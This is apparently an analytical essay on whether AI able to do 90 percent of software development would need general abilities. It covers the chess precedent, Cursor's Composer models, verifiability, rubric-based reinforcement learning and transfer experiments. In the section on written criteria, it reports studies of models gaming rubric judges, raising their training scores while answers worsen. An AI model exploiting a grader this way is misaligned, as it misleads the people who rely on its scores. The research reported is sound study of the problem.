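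Erdil and colleagues expect that AI will first write the vast majority of code, while engineers spend more of their time deciding what a program should cover, planning features, testing and coordinating teams. When AI can do those things too, engineers could move into managing other engineers, managing products or running software companies. On their account, companies will stop needing people with software expertise only when AI can do nearly everything that a person can do at a computer. Software engineering might therefore be among the first office jobs to be partly automated, but the whole profession would be automated only after AI had taken over a large share of other office work.

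The essay dates from May 2025 and describes coding agents that engineers had to keep "on a very short leash". Agents have improved a lot since, but this doesn't affect the argument, which is about what full automation would involve. The three write for Mechanize, a company that supplies AI laboratories with simulated workplaces for training models and hopes eventually to enable the automation of all valuable work. Mechanize therefore has a commercial interest in the essay's separate claim that progress depends on more and better simulated workplaces.

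The main weakness is that software engineering counts as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. Almost any profession would be among the last to be automated by a standard like this. Accountants whose bookkeeping AI has taken over can become finance directors, and later chief executives. If accounting counts as fully automated only when no company benefits from having someone with accounting expertise in any of those jobs, accounting will be automated last too. The conclusion that software engineering will be automated last follows mostly from counting every job an engineer could move into as part of software engineering.

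The essay is also about automating 100 percent of the work, so its reasoning gives little support to a threshold of 90 percent. Erdil and colleagues expect a long period in which AI does most of what engineers used to do but cannot yet replace office workers in general. If they are right, it is roughly true that AI would need the skills of every other job to automate software development completely, but it would not need them all to automate most of it.

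Others expect software to be automated much sooner than other work. In *Cognition*, the developer swyx explained joining the coding company of that name with a forecast that AI would master coding in a fifth of the time needed for full AGI, and that coding alone would capture 80 percent of AGI's value. The figures come from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20 percent of the effort often produces 80 percent of the results, not from measurement. Still, the forecast shows that people who work on coding agents can see software as a separate and easier goal.

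### What the automated 90 percent contains

The answer depends on which 90 percent of software development the AI does. If it does the routine part, little follows about other jobs, because few other jobs consist of routine programming. If its work includes finding out what clients need, making judgements and coordinating with colleagues, then it already has the abilities that other office jobs require, but the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

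People have long divided software work into a routine part and a difficult part. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, separated the essential tasks of working out the complex concepts that make up a program from the accidental tasks of expressing them in a programming language. Tilkov (2004), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, quotes Brooks's view that the hardest single part is "deciding precisely what to build". MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) describes a similar division, in which AI would untangle messy code and move old systems to new ones while engineers concentrated on design and on problems that nobody had solved before.

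One reply is that 90 percent is too much for the routine part alone. Whether this is right depends on how developers' hours divide. Let *g* be the share of hours that goes to work requiring general abilities, such as settling requirements, designing the system and coordinating with others. If AI does 90 percent of all the hours, people do only 10 percent. Even if all of that 10 percent is general work, AI must be doing at least this share of the general work:

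(*g* − 0.1) / *g*

| General work as a share of developers' hours | Least share of the general work that AI must be doing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |

For example, if 12 hours of a 40-hour week are general work and AI does 90 percent of the total, people do only 4 hours, so AI must do at least 8 of the 12 general hours.

This reply is strong if general work takes up a large share of the week. No study has measured *g*, which varies with how companies divide up jobs. Cooper, who writes the blog Staccato Signals, distinguishes coding from the work of the analyst, who finds out from the customer what to automate, and the designer, who decides how to meet the requirements. Developers have often filled all three roles at once. In companies where product managers talk to the customers, *g* is smaller for developers, and an AI could do 90 percent of their work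 with less general ability.

The calculation also treats every hour of general work as equally hard. The AI might do the easier two thirds, such as asking a client which date format to use, and leave the hardest third to people, such as getting two departments to agree on what counts as a sale. It would then have shown considerable general ability, but less than the whole job requires.

Another reply is that routine software work already requires general skills. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, provides good evidence for this. Cursor built a benchmark from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median request was only 390 characters, while the medians for public benchmarks ranged from 1,185 to 3,055. Yet the median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench. Much as Rich and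 Waters would have expected, developers give short instructions and leave the agent to work out the rest.

In one task, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with logs that contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in another tool, which translated the code in a way that made the program store its first error and report it again later. To find this, the agent has to form hypotheses, weigh evidence and ignore distractions, much as a doctor or an auditor does.

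So even bug fixing is far from mechanical, and an AI that did 90 percent of software work would have more general ability than you'd expect if you thought of that work as "routine". But the engineers who wrote these requests were asking about their own software, so the agent didn't have to learn a hospital's pay rules or find out what a nervous client really wanted. The benchmark is good evidence of the ability to diagnose problems and interpret short instructions, but weak evidence of abilities that involve other people.

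The charge of circularity is less serious than it looks. The premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion in some sense, but the argument can still be useful if people can check the premises without first checking the conclusion. A researcher could do that here by testing an AI on developers' tasks, including those that involve clients and colleagues, without asking it to draft a contract or prepare a tax return. If the AI passed, the researcher would have learned something new about its judgement.

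However, the researcher would have seen this judgement only in software projects. To conclude that the AI could also judge whether a contract is fair, the researcher would have to assume that judgement carries over from software to law. People's judgement carries over to some extent, though even a very good engineer needs years of training to become a good lawyer. Whether an AI's judgement carries over depends on how AI systems learn, not on how software development is defined. The requirement reading is therefore circular unless it relies on the premise about transfer.

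The claim that automating 90 percent of software development requires the skills of every other job is therefore unproven. An AI that could do that much would probably need considerable general ability, especially if developers spend much of their week dealing with clients and colleagues. But these arguments don't rule out an AI that can do this work and still fails at most other office jobs.

### Chess as a precedent

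People have made a similar argument about chess, that beating the best players would require general intelligence, and they were wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published in 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program might someday beat anyone at chess, but that it would not be only a chess player. Such programs, he wrote, "will be programs of general intelligence", and one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

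In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes as a specialised chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It had lost a match to him in 1996, but Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved by then. Davis noted that Deep Blue could only produce extraordinarily good moves, and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

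"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in February 1996, according to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. He added that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had made a different mistake when he predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He later admitted that he had not foreseen how much the machines would rely on brute force.

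Many commentators concluded that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it worked by considering about 200 million sequences of moves per second. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this was the wrong reason, since any explanation of intelligence will describe it in terms of smaller steps that look just as mindless, as the workings of neurons do. He thought Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was narrow, and could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He also compared it to an aeroplane, which really does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter used the same comparison to make the opposite point.

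McDermott's distinction matters for software because the requirement reading is about whether a coding agent can do other jobs, not whether it truly thinks or how much its methods resemble a programmer's. Hofstadter wrongly assumed that because people play chess with general abilities, a machine would need them too. The same inference about software could also be wrong. Human developers learn new fields and plan their work, but a machine might get the same results in another way.

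One precedent cannot show that software will follow the same pattern as chess, and the two differ in several ways. Yampolskiy points out that chess is not AI-complete because a chessboard can hold only a limited amount of information. Nobody can encode a question about tax law as a chess position, but a request for a program can be about tax law or any other subject.

Chess also has a fixed goal and hides nothing from the players. In 1996, the philosopher John Searle called it mathematically "a trivial game" because both players have perfect information, which is not true of football or war. A client who asks for a program may be unsure of what they want, leave out something important and change their mind on seeing the first version. Some software tasks resemble chess, such as making a slow calculation run faster without changing its result. A system could become excellent at such tasks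 while learning little about clients.

IBM built Deep Blue for chess, and it could do nothing else, whereas today's coding agents start as language models trained on text about almost every subject. So far, the cheapest way to build a good coding agent has been to train one of these general models further.

### A coding specialist

The closest thing to a Deep Blue for software is probably Composer 2, described in Cursor's report. Cursor trained it further on a large body of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated versions of its customers' coding sessions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said the aim was to devote everything the model can store to software engineering inside Cursor. The company's co-founder Aman Sanger said the model "won't help you do your taxes" and wouldn't be able to write poems,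 according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

In March 2026, Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on Cursor's benchmark, compared with 58.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which are both general models. Cursor had apparently built a model that could program about as well as the best general models but could do little else. If so, this would be strong evidence against the claim that software work requires the skills of every other job.

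But Composer 2 is much less like Deep Blue than Sanger's remark suggests. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, a language model with about a trillion parameters made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports Sanger as saying that Composer 2 learned only from code, but this can be true only of the training that Cursor added. Composer 2 may well have kept much of Kimi's knowledge of tax. Sanger made his remark about taxes partly to explain why the model is cheap, and he gave no test results. And a score of 61 percent on one company's benchmark does not prove that a model can do 90 percent of software development.

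Its successor, Composer 2.5, used the same base model. It scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. So specialisation has brought a model close to the best general ones, but not ahead of them. General models have captured most of the market for coding, according to the article, though specialists can compete on speed and price.

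The same article reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch. If a model trained only on code could do 90 percent of software development but could not fill in a tax return, it would refute the requirement reading, much as Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's guess. Such a model may be hard to build, because it would need to learn ordinary language to understand clients' requests, and a model that learns ordinary language from text also learns a great deal about the world.

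## Why AI learned programming before other work

AI companies train their general models on text about law, medicine and accounting as well as software, yet the models became good at programming first. Patel told Karpathy in 2025 that this surprised him. He would have expected AI on its way to AGI to take over small tasks across all office work, including consulting and accounting. Instead, AI was taking over task after task from programmers, and coding dominated AI companies' revenue from API access.

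One explanation is that programming has features most jobs lack. A computer can test the results, the internet is full of programmers' work, their tools already run on text, and AI companies put their effort there first. If these features explain AI's success, its skill at software is weak evidence that it can do other jobs. How weak depends on which feature matters most, because some would be much easier to reproduce in other fields than others.

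### Results that a computer can test

A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result using few resources. Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn, because it determines how much a model can practise. He says a model can practise only if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically.

A single step of reinforcement learning shows why the score matters. Suppose a payroll program fails to pay nurses for the part of a night shift that falls after midnight. With GRPO, a common training method that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Dropout*, the step goes like this:

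1. The model writes 16 separate fixes for the bug.
2. A computer runs each fix against a set of tests, one of which checks that a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. counts as eight hours. A fix scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 fixes pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each fix that passed gets +1.73 and each that failed gets −0.58.
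4. The software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write fixes like those with positive numbers and less likely to write fixes like the others.

Nobody has to read the 16 fixes, so a company can repeat the step on thousands of bugs. But if all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that bug, so the task can't be far beyond what the model can already do.

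Now suppose the hospital wants a contract with the firm that maintains the program, and the model writes 16 drafts. Only the scoring would work differently. The real test of a contract is a dispute, which may come years later or never, and the hospital can sign only one draft. Lawyers could score the drafts instead, but that would be slow. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions and sampled 16 answers to each. If an expert needed 15 minutes per answer, scoring one pass through a set of that size would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Experts also disagree about what good work looks like, as Kahn notes they did on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks.

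Treatment plans are harder still. A doctor can't try 16 plans on one patient and start over after each, and a patient may recover despite a bad plan or die despite a good one. Kahn says that law has no compiler and a treatment plan has no unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each part of a program.

Some legal questions have a standard answer, but a contract does not. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a model that earned points for matching the standard answer to a question, using the right format, and giving reasoning that a second language model judged legally sound.

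Tests also help after training, because a coding agent can keep correcting its program until the program passes them. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, considers it an open question how many other kinds of office work can be checked and corrected this way. He says it is much harder to tell whether AI has prepared a lawsuit well. Lawyers have already run into this problem, and by April 2026 a database of court cases involving material that AI had made up held 1,228 entries.

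How easy work is to check affects AI's sales as well as its skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that customers first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they can check these in seconds. Coding's large share of AI revenue may therefore exaggerate how much better AI is at coding than at other work.

Tests also do not capture everything that matters in software. According to Reed, maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

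### Records of the work itself

Reed puts more weight on what models learn from. For most jobs, he argues, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so a model that learns to predict a president's biography is not learning to be president. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is what programmers produce, and a model that learns to predict it is learning to write it.

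His example is the card game Dominion, about which people have written plenty of strategy advice. He says Claude can write convincingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it, and compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the data AI needed to learn coding. He thinks most other work similarly lacks ready-made data.

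This is too pessimistic about some professions. Courts publish judgments, and listed companies often have to publish important contracts, so a model can learn from lawyers' actual work. Reed himself makes an exception for some legal, marketing and communications work. But a published contract is usually just the final version. It doesn't show what the client asked for, which drafts the other side refused, or whether a clause later caused a dispute. A public software project often preserves every change, along with the bug report that prompted it, the reviewers' objections and the tests the new version had to pass.

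Even these projects leave out much of a developer's job. For example, they rarely include the conversation in which a payroll clerk explains why the hospital doesn't use the official overtime rule. If AI learned programming first because so much of it is recorded, AI should be weakest at the parts of software development that nobody writes down, which are also the parts most like other office jobs.

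### Tools and investment

Karpathy told Patel that AI learned programming first mainly because language models work best with text, and programmers do nearly everything in text. Programmers had also already built tools that an agent could use, such as the "diff", which shows exactly which lines a change adds and removes. He contrasted this with slides, which are visual. When an agent moves a chart or shrinks a heading, no standard tool shows what it changed, so someone would have to build one first.

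Patel doubted that this was the whole explanation, because models also did badly at text-only tasks. He had tried using them to rewrite transcripts of his interviews and pick out good clips. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried using them to write flashcards for spaced repetition, a way of memorising things by reviewing them at growing intervals. Matuschak gave the models examples, trained them further on good cards and let them look up relevant material, but never got cards that satisfied him. Karpathy conceded that he had no very good answer, but suggested that code is more structured than ordinary prose.

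Both stories date from 2025 and come from demanding users, so today's models might do better. They still show that having everything in text was not enough, because the tasks lacked a quick test. You can run a program right away to see whether it crashes, but you have to wait months to learn whether a flashcard helped somebody remember the answer. Missing tools are the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since a company that wanted a "diff" for slides could write one.

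Investment could also explain much of AI's head start in programming. Willison attributes the improvement in coding agents in November 2025 to OpenAI and Anthropic "throwing everything they had" at code. Kahn reads Shumer as implying that other fields lag only because companies optimise for coding first and work on the rest later. On this view, AI is not inherently better suited to programming than to law or accountancy.

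Investment and testability are hard to separate as causes, since one reason to invest in code is that it is easy to test. But they lead to different forecasts. If investment was the main cause, other fields should catch up soon after companies spend money on them, whereas if testability was, companies must first develop a way to score the work. Kahn reports that companies have started paying for this, giving millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruit accountants, lawyers and doctors to assess AI's work.

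### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepts that AI learned verifiable tasks first but expects it to learn the rest too. Patel had asked him why companies train models to use particular programs, such as Excel or a web browser, if the models will soon be able to learn on the job. Amodei answered that companies train models on many tasks so that they will learn to do others, not to teach them every skill.

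Amodei saw OpenAI's early language models become more general when they were trained on broader data. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it could roughly estimate the next price. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is at a similar turning point. Companies began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks.

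One weakness of the comparison is that the broad sample of text GPT-2 needed already existed, so OpenAI only had to collect it. Reinforcement learning needs scored tasks, and for most jobs someone has to create them. Reed relays an account by Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building each simulated task to correct one observed failure. If breadth makes a model generalise, achieving it through reinforcement learning will cost far more than it did for GPT-2.

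Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, but he gave no figures. Reed, who finds the comparison with GPT-2 weak, argues that AI companies would have demonstrated such generalisation by now if they had it. This argument is not strong evidence either, because companies keep many of their results private. Researchers could settle the question directly with a controlled experiment, by training a model on code and measuring how its other abilities change.

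Amodei sees a 90 percent chance that AI will be as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He sees almost no chance that it will fail at coding in that time, but he is a little less sure about work that nobody can easily check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He worries that AI might do all the work that can be verified but only part of the rest.

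Patel replied that in such a world AI might not automate software engineering either, because that job also includes unverifiable work. This limits the objection from testability, because AI that is good only at what a computer can check will stall before it does 90 percent of the work, measured by developers' hours from request to working result. AI that reaches 90 percent by that measure has probably learned to do a good deal of work that tests don't measure, so testability can't fully explain its success.

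### Scoring by written criteria

Companies can also try to make other work verifiable, rather than relying on generalisation alone. The main method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for each task, and have a second language model judge which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal and colleagues treat a code test as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that a computer can check exactly.

In one version of their method, each criterion has a weight, and an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The example below is about a patient who has a throat infection and is allergic to penicillin. It uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights for their four grades of criterion, from essential to optional, with a separate grade for avoiding a serious mistake.

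| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes an antibiotic that works against the infection (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when the patient should come back (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains the dose in plain language (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids drugs the patient is allergic to (serious mistake) | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **0.76** | **0.69** |

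Plan B prescribes penicillin and could kill the patient, yet it scores almost as well as a plan that doesn't mention a follow-up visit. If most of the other plans in the group scored below 0.69, training would make the model more likely to write plans like B. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall score.

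A model trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, than a model whose judge had no criteria. But the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers in both the training and the test, so part of the gain may have come from learning which answers that judge scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, where this risk was much lower, the gain was 7 percent. The criteria also had to draw on expert knowledge. When a language model wrote them without seeing a reference answer, HealthBench scores fell from 35.9 to 32.0 percent.

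Two studies from 2026 confirm that models learning to get higher marks from a judge without giving better answers is a serious problem. Yang and colleagues trained a model using one judge's marks on medical criteria and had a stronger judge mark it too. Both marks rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31 percent after about 240 training steps and then began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 percent. Leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any particular one, reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

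*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a weak training judge decided that a medical model had newly met a criterion. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of these decisions at the start of training and 65 percent by the end. With a better training judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

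Better judges solved only part of the problem. The three strong models rated the trained model's answers higher on 86 percent of the prompts when they used the criteria, but rated the original model's higher on 78 percent when they compared the answers without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90 percent of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9 percent penalised errors or required leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

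Other results are more encouraging. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70 percent of their assessments. Human assessments are a useful check because another model might share the blind spots of the judge used in training. In *RAR²* (2026), Yin, Huang and colleagues had a judge assess every criterion five times and found that over 40 percent of the signals from medical criteria were unstable, meaning that the judge's verdict on the same answer varied. Ignoring the unreliable criteria raised the average score of the larger of two models from 43.9 to 47.5 percent across tests that included medicine, law and finance. These tests also use written criteria, so they can't show whether the answers got worse in ways the criteria don't cover. *LexReward* (2026) applies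 the approach to legal work, using criteria from a general taxonomy of legal quality.

Written criteria extend reinforcement learning beyond code and mathematics, but the scores are less reliable and models learn to exploit them. All these experiments used small models, and the leading companies may have better unpublished methods. A judge also has to improve as the model it grades improves, whereas a software test, such as one that checks the calculated length of a night shift, works equally well however skilled the programmer is.

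### Mathematics as a test case

The mathematics results of 2026 seem at first to support Amodei, because they suggest that AI is general. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

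But mathematics shares the features that made programming easy to learn. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a company could repeat the training step for the payroll bug with theorems, using Lean in place of the tests. Proofs are text, and journals publish the proofs themselves, though not the failed attempts. AI companies have also invested heavily in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, objected that the companies were using famous problems as a benchmark. One would therefore expect these results whether AI had become general or excelled only where a computer can check the answer.

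AI's results in mathematics show that it does more in verifiable fields than try things until something works. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof about how quickly computers can multiply large grids of numbers. Part of the result was a faster method, which someone might find by trial and error. The other part was a proof that no method can be fundamentally faster, which takes a long argument about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Many researchers had expected a different answer. Trial and error should also favour counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

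The way reinforcement learning works also suggests that models generalise to some extent within mathematics. A model can't learn to solve a famous open problem by practising on it, because every attempt would fail and get the same score. It has to practise on easier theorems or smaller parts of the problem, then combine what it has learned into a new argument. Lawyers and scientists also need to plan arguments over many pages and abandon approaches that don't work.

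However, these abilities are more useful when a checker can identify correct answers. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a famous conjecture on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will pick out the correct proof. A model with a 1 percent chance of drafting an excellent contract would produce about five excellent ones in 500 attempts, but it would be of little use to a law firm because a lawyer would have to read all 500 to find them.

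Mathematicians also do work that no proof checker can assess. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined passed a check by the computer program Lean, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it. But the committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests, a fault Lean can't detect. The Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard solutions as only a proxy for understanding, which they see as the real goal. Deciding which problems are worth solving and explaining why a result matters are much closer to what lawyers and doctors do than proving theorems is. If AI became as good at these tasks as it is at proving theorems, that would be better evidence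 of general ability than another famous proof.

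## Whether skill at programming carries over to other abilities

Amodei and Reed disagree about whether training a model on tasks that a computer can check makes it better at other work. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments. When training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on another, they call the improvement "transfer".

Comparisons of released models provide another kind of evidence. If the models that program best also tend to do best on questions about science or law, an observer can use programming scores to predict the others. This correlation wouldn't show that training on programming caused the other skills, because a company may have trained its best model more on everything.

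Skill at programming could carry over to other tasks because a language model uses the same set of numbers, its parameters, for everything it writes. When the model practised on the payroll bug, the attempts that passed the tests may often have been those in which it reread the request and tried a shift that crosses midnight. Training would then make rereading and trying awkward cases more likely, and the model might do the same when it drafts a contract. But it might learn only that payroll programs need a special rule for midnight, or even get worse at contracts if the training changed parameters needed for that skill.

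### Code in pretraining

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 small models on different mixtures of code and text. One learned from 400 billion tokens, or fragments, of text with the code removed. Another started with an even mixture of code and text, then continued with mostly text. The second model scored 8.2 percent higher than the text-only model on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, and about 4 percent higher on general-knowledge questions. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 on the reasoning tests would become about 54.

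A third model spent the first half of its training on code alone. It scored 8.8 percent higher on reasoning than the text-only model, although it was trained on less than half as much ordinary text. Training on code apparently improved these models' reasoning in a way that more text would not have.

Too much code in the training data weakened other abilities. In a separate experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, so that every extra token of code replaced a token of text. The model with 25 percent code reasoned best, scoring 3.4 percent higher than the one with none. The model trained only on code did 18.3 percent worse at reasoning and 86 percent worse on general knowledge, but it was the best of the six at programming. That makes it a small-scale example of the narrow programmer that would refute the requirement reading. However, the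 programming tests covered only short functions, which are far from 90 percent of a developer's work.

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) also varied the share of code in the training data. For some models they replaced text with code, and for others they added code without changing the amount of text. More code improved performance on tests that require combining familiar parts in new ways.

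These experiments support the idea that training on code improves other abilities, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a current model gets better at programming. The largest of Aryabumi and colleagues' models had 2.8 billion parameters, while some of today's have a trillion. Current models also already have whatever general benefit code brings, because companies began including it in pretraining long ago. For example, it made up 17 percent of the data for Meta's Llama 3.

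### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

The main question now is what further reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and trained both on the same mathematics problems and nothing else. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and the other to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model.

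| Test (percent correct) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

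Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table, including the programming score by 11 points. Training by imitation produced nearly as high a mathematics score (49.8, compared with 53.8) but made the model worse at programming, conversation and following instructions. How well an AI's skill in one field predicts its other skills therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

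Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. They measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the original's. On mathematics questions, the activity had moved less than half as far after reinforcement learning as after imitation. But on everyday language tasks, where imitation did the most harm, it had moved almost equally far in both copies, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

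Solving mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model enough about planning to explain its enormous gain on the planning test. The model may have often failed to answer in the form the test required, and learned to do so during training.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion. The researchers trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems with the same method and settings. The researchers then gave each copy 16 tests covering mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

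The copies trained on code and on mathematics both got better at programming but significantly worse at the tests of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but, surprisingly, got worse at the knowledge tests. On this evidence, practice at programming does not help with law or medicine.

Hu and colleagues also took 18 existing models that other developers had trained further and compared each with its earlier version. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields covered by the extra training and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Results varied widely, even among programming models. One gained 25 points in programming and 24 in other fields, while another gained 30 in programming but lost 23 in other fields.

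Some of these scores probably measure something other than knowledge. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medicine, so guessing would score about a third. One of the original models scored only 3 percent, presumably because it rarely gave its answer in a form the grader recognised. A change in such a score could mean that training changed how the model writes its answers but not its medical knowledge.

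### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments started with models at different stages of training. Huan and colleagues used a model that had never had reinforcement learning, while Hu and colleagues' main experiment used one that had already learned to reason step by step by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The first round of reinforcement learning may teach a model to work through a problem before answering, which is useful in almost any field. After that, further training may mostly teach it things specific to the field it is trained in.

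Several results fit this explanation. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on a Llama model that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points, whereas the main model's had fallen by 1.81. They treat even this gain as further evidence of weak transfer, because the gain in mathematics was much larger. They also found that the gap between the trained field and other fields widened as training went on.

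In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 requests each, using the same optimisation method. They trained one copy on mathematics and checked its answers automatically. They trained another on ordinary chat requests and scored its replies with a separate model trained on people's preferences.

Mathematics training raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the training set contained almost no programming. Chat training raised it to 82.3 percent. Since two such different kinds of training helped about equally, most of the gain probably doesn't come from anything particular to mathematics. The training may mainly have helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining. Most of the improvement in mathematics and programming also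 appeared within the first 1,000 requests.

How much transfer a study finds also depends on its choice of tests. In Yin and colleagues' study, the mathematics copy won 30 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, up from 4 percent, but the chat copy won 61 percent. What a model practised therefore made a large difference on open-ended requests, although it made little difference on the programming tests.

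Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on each of four fields (mathematics, code, database queries and general questions) and tested it on the other three. They used statistical bounds on its performance rather than ordinary scores. Nine of the twelve combinations improved. Training on mathematics helped in all three other fields, by as much as 25.9 points on general questions, so the three combinations that did not improve all involved training on one of the other fields.

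Hu and colleagues likewise found that training on mathematics helped with code more than training on code helped with mathematics. Many of the best results on transfer come from training on mathematics, so they probably make programming look more useful for other fields than it is.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports a controlled case in which a model learned valid methods for its training tasks through reinforcement learning, but changed its methods and failed when the tasks changed. Training that targeted the methods themselves helped considerably. A company that wants skills to transfer may therefore have to train for that, rather than assume it will come with higher coding scores.

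### Habits that could be useful in any job

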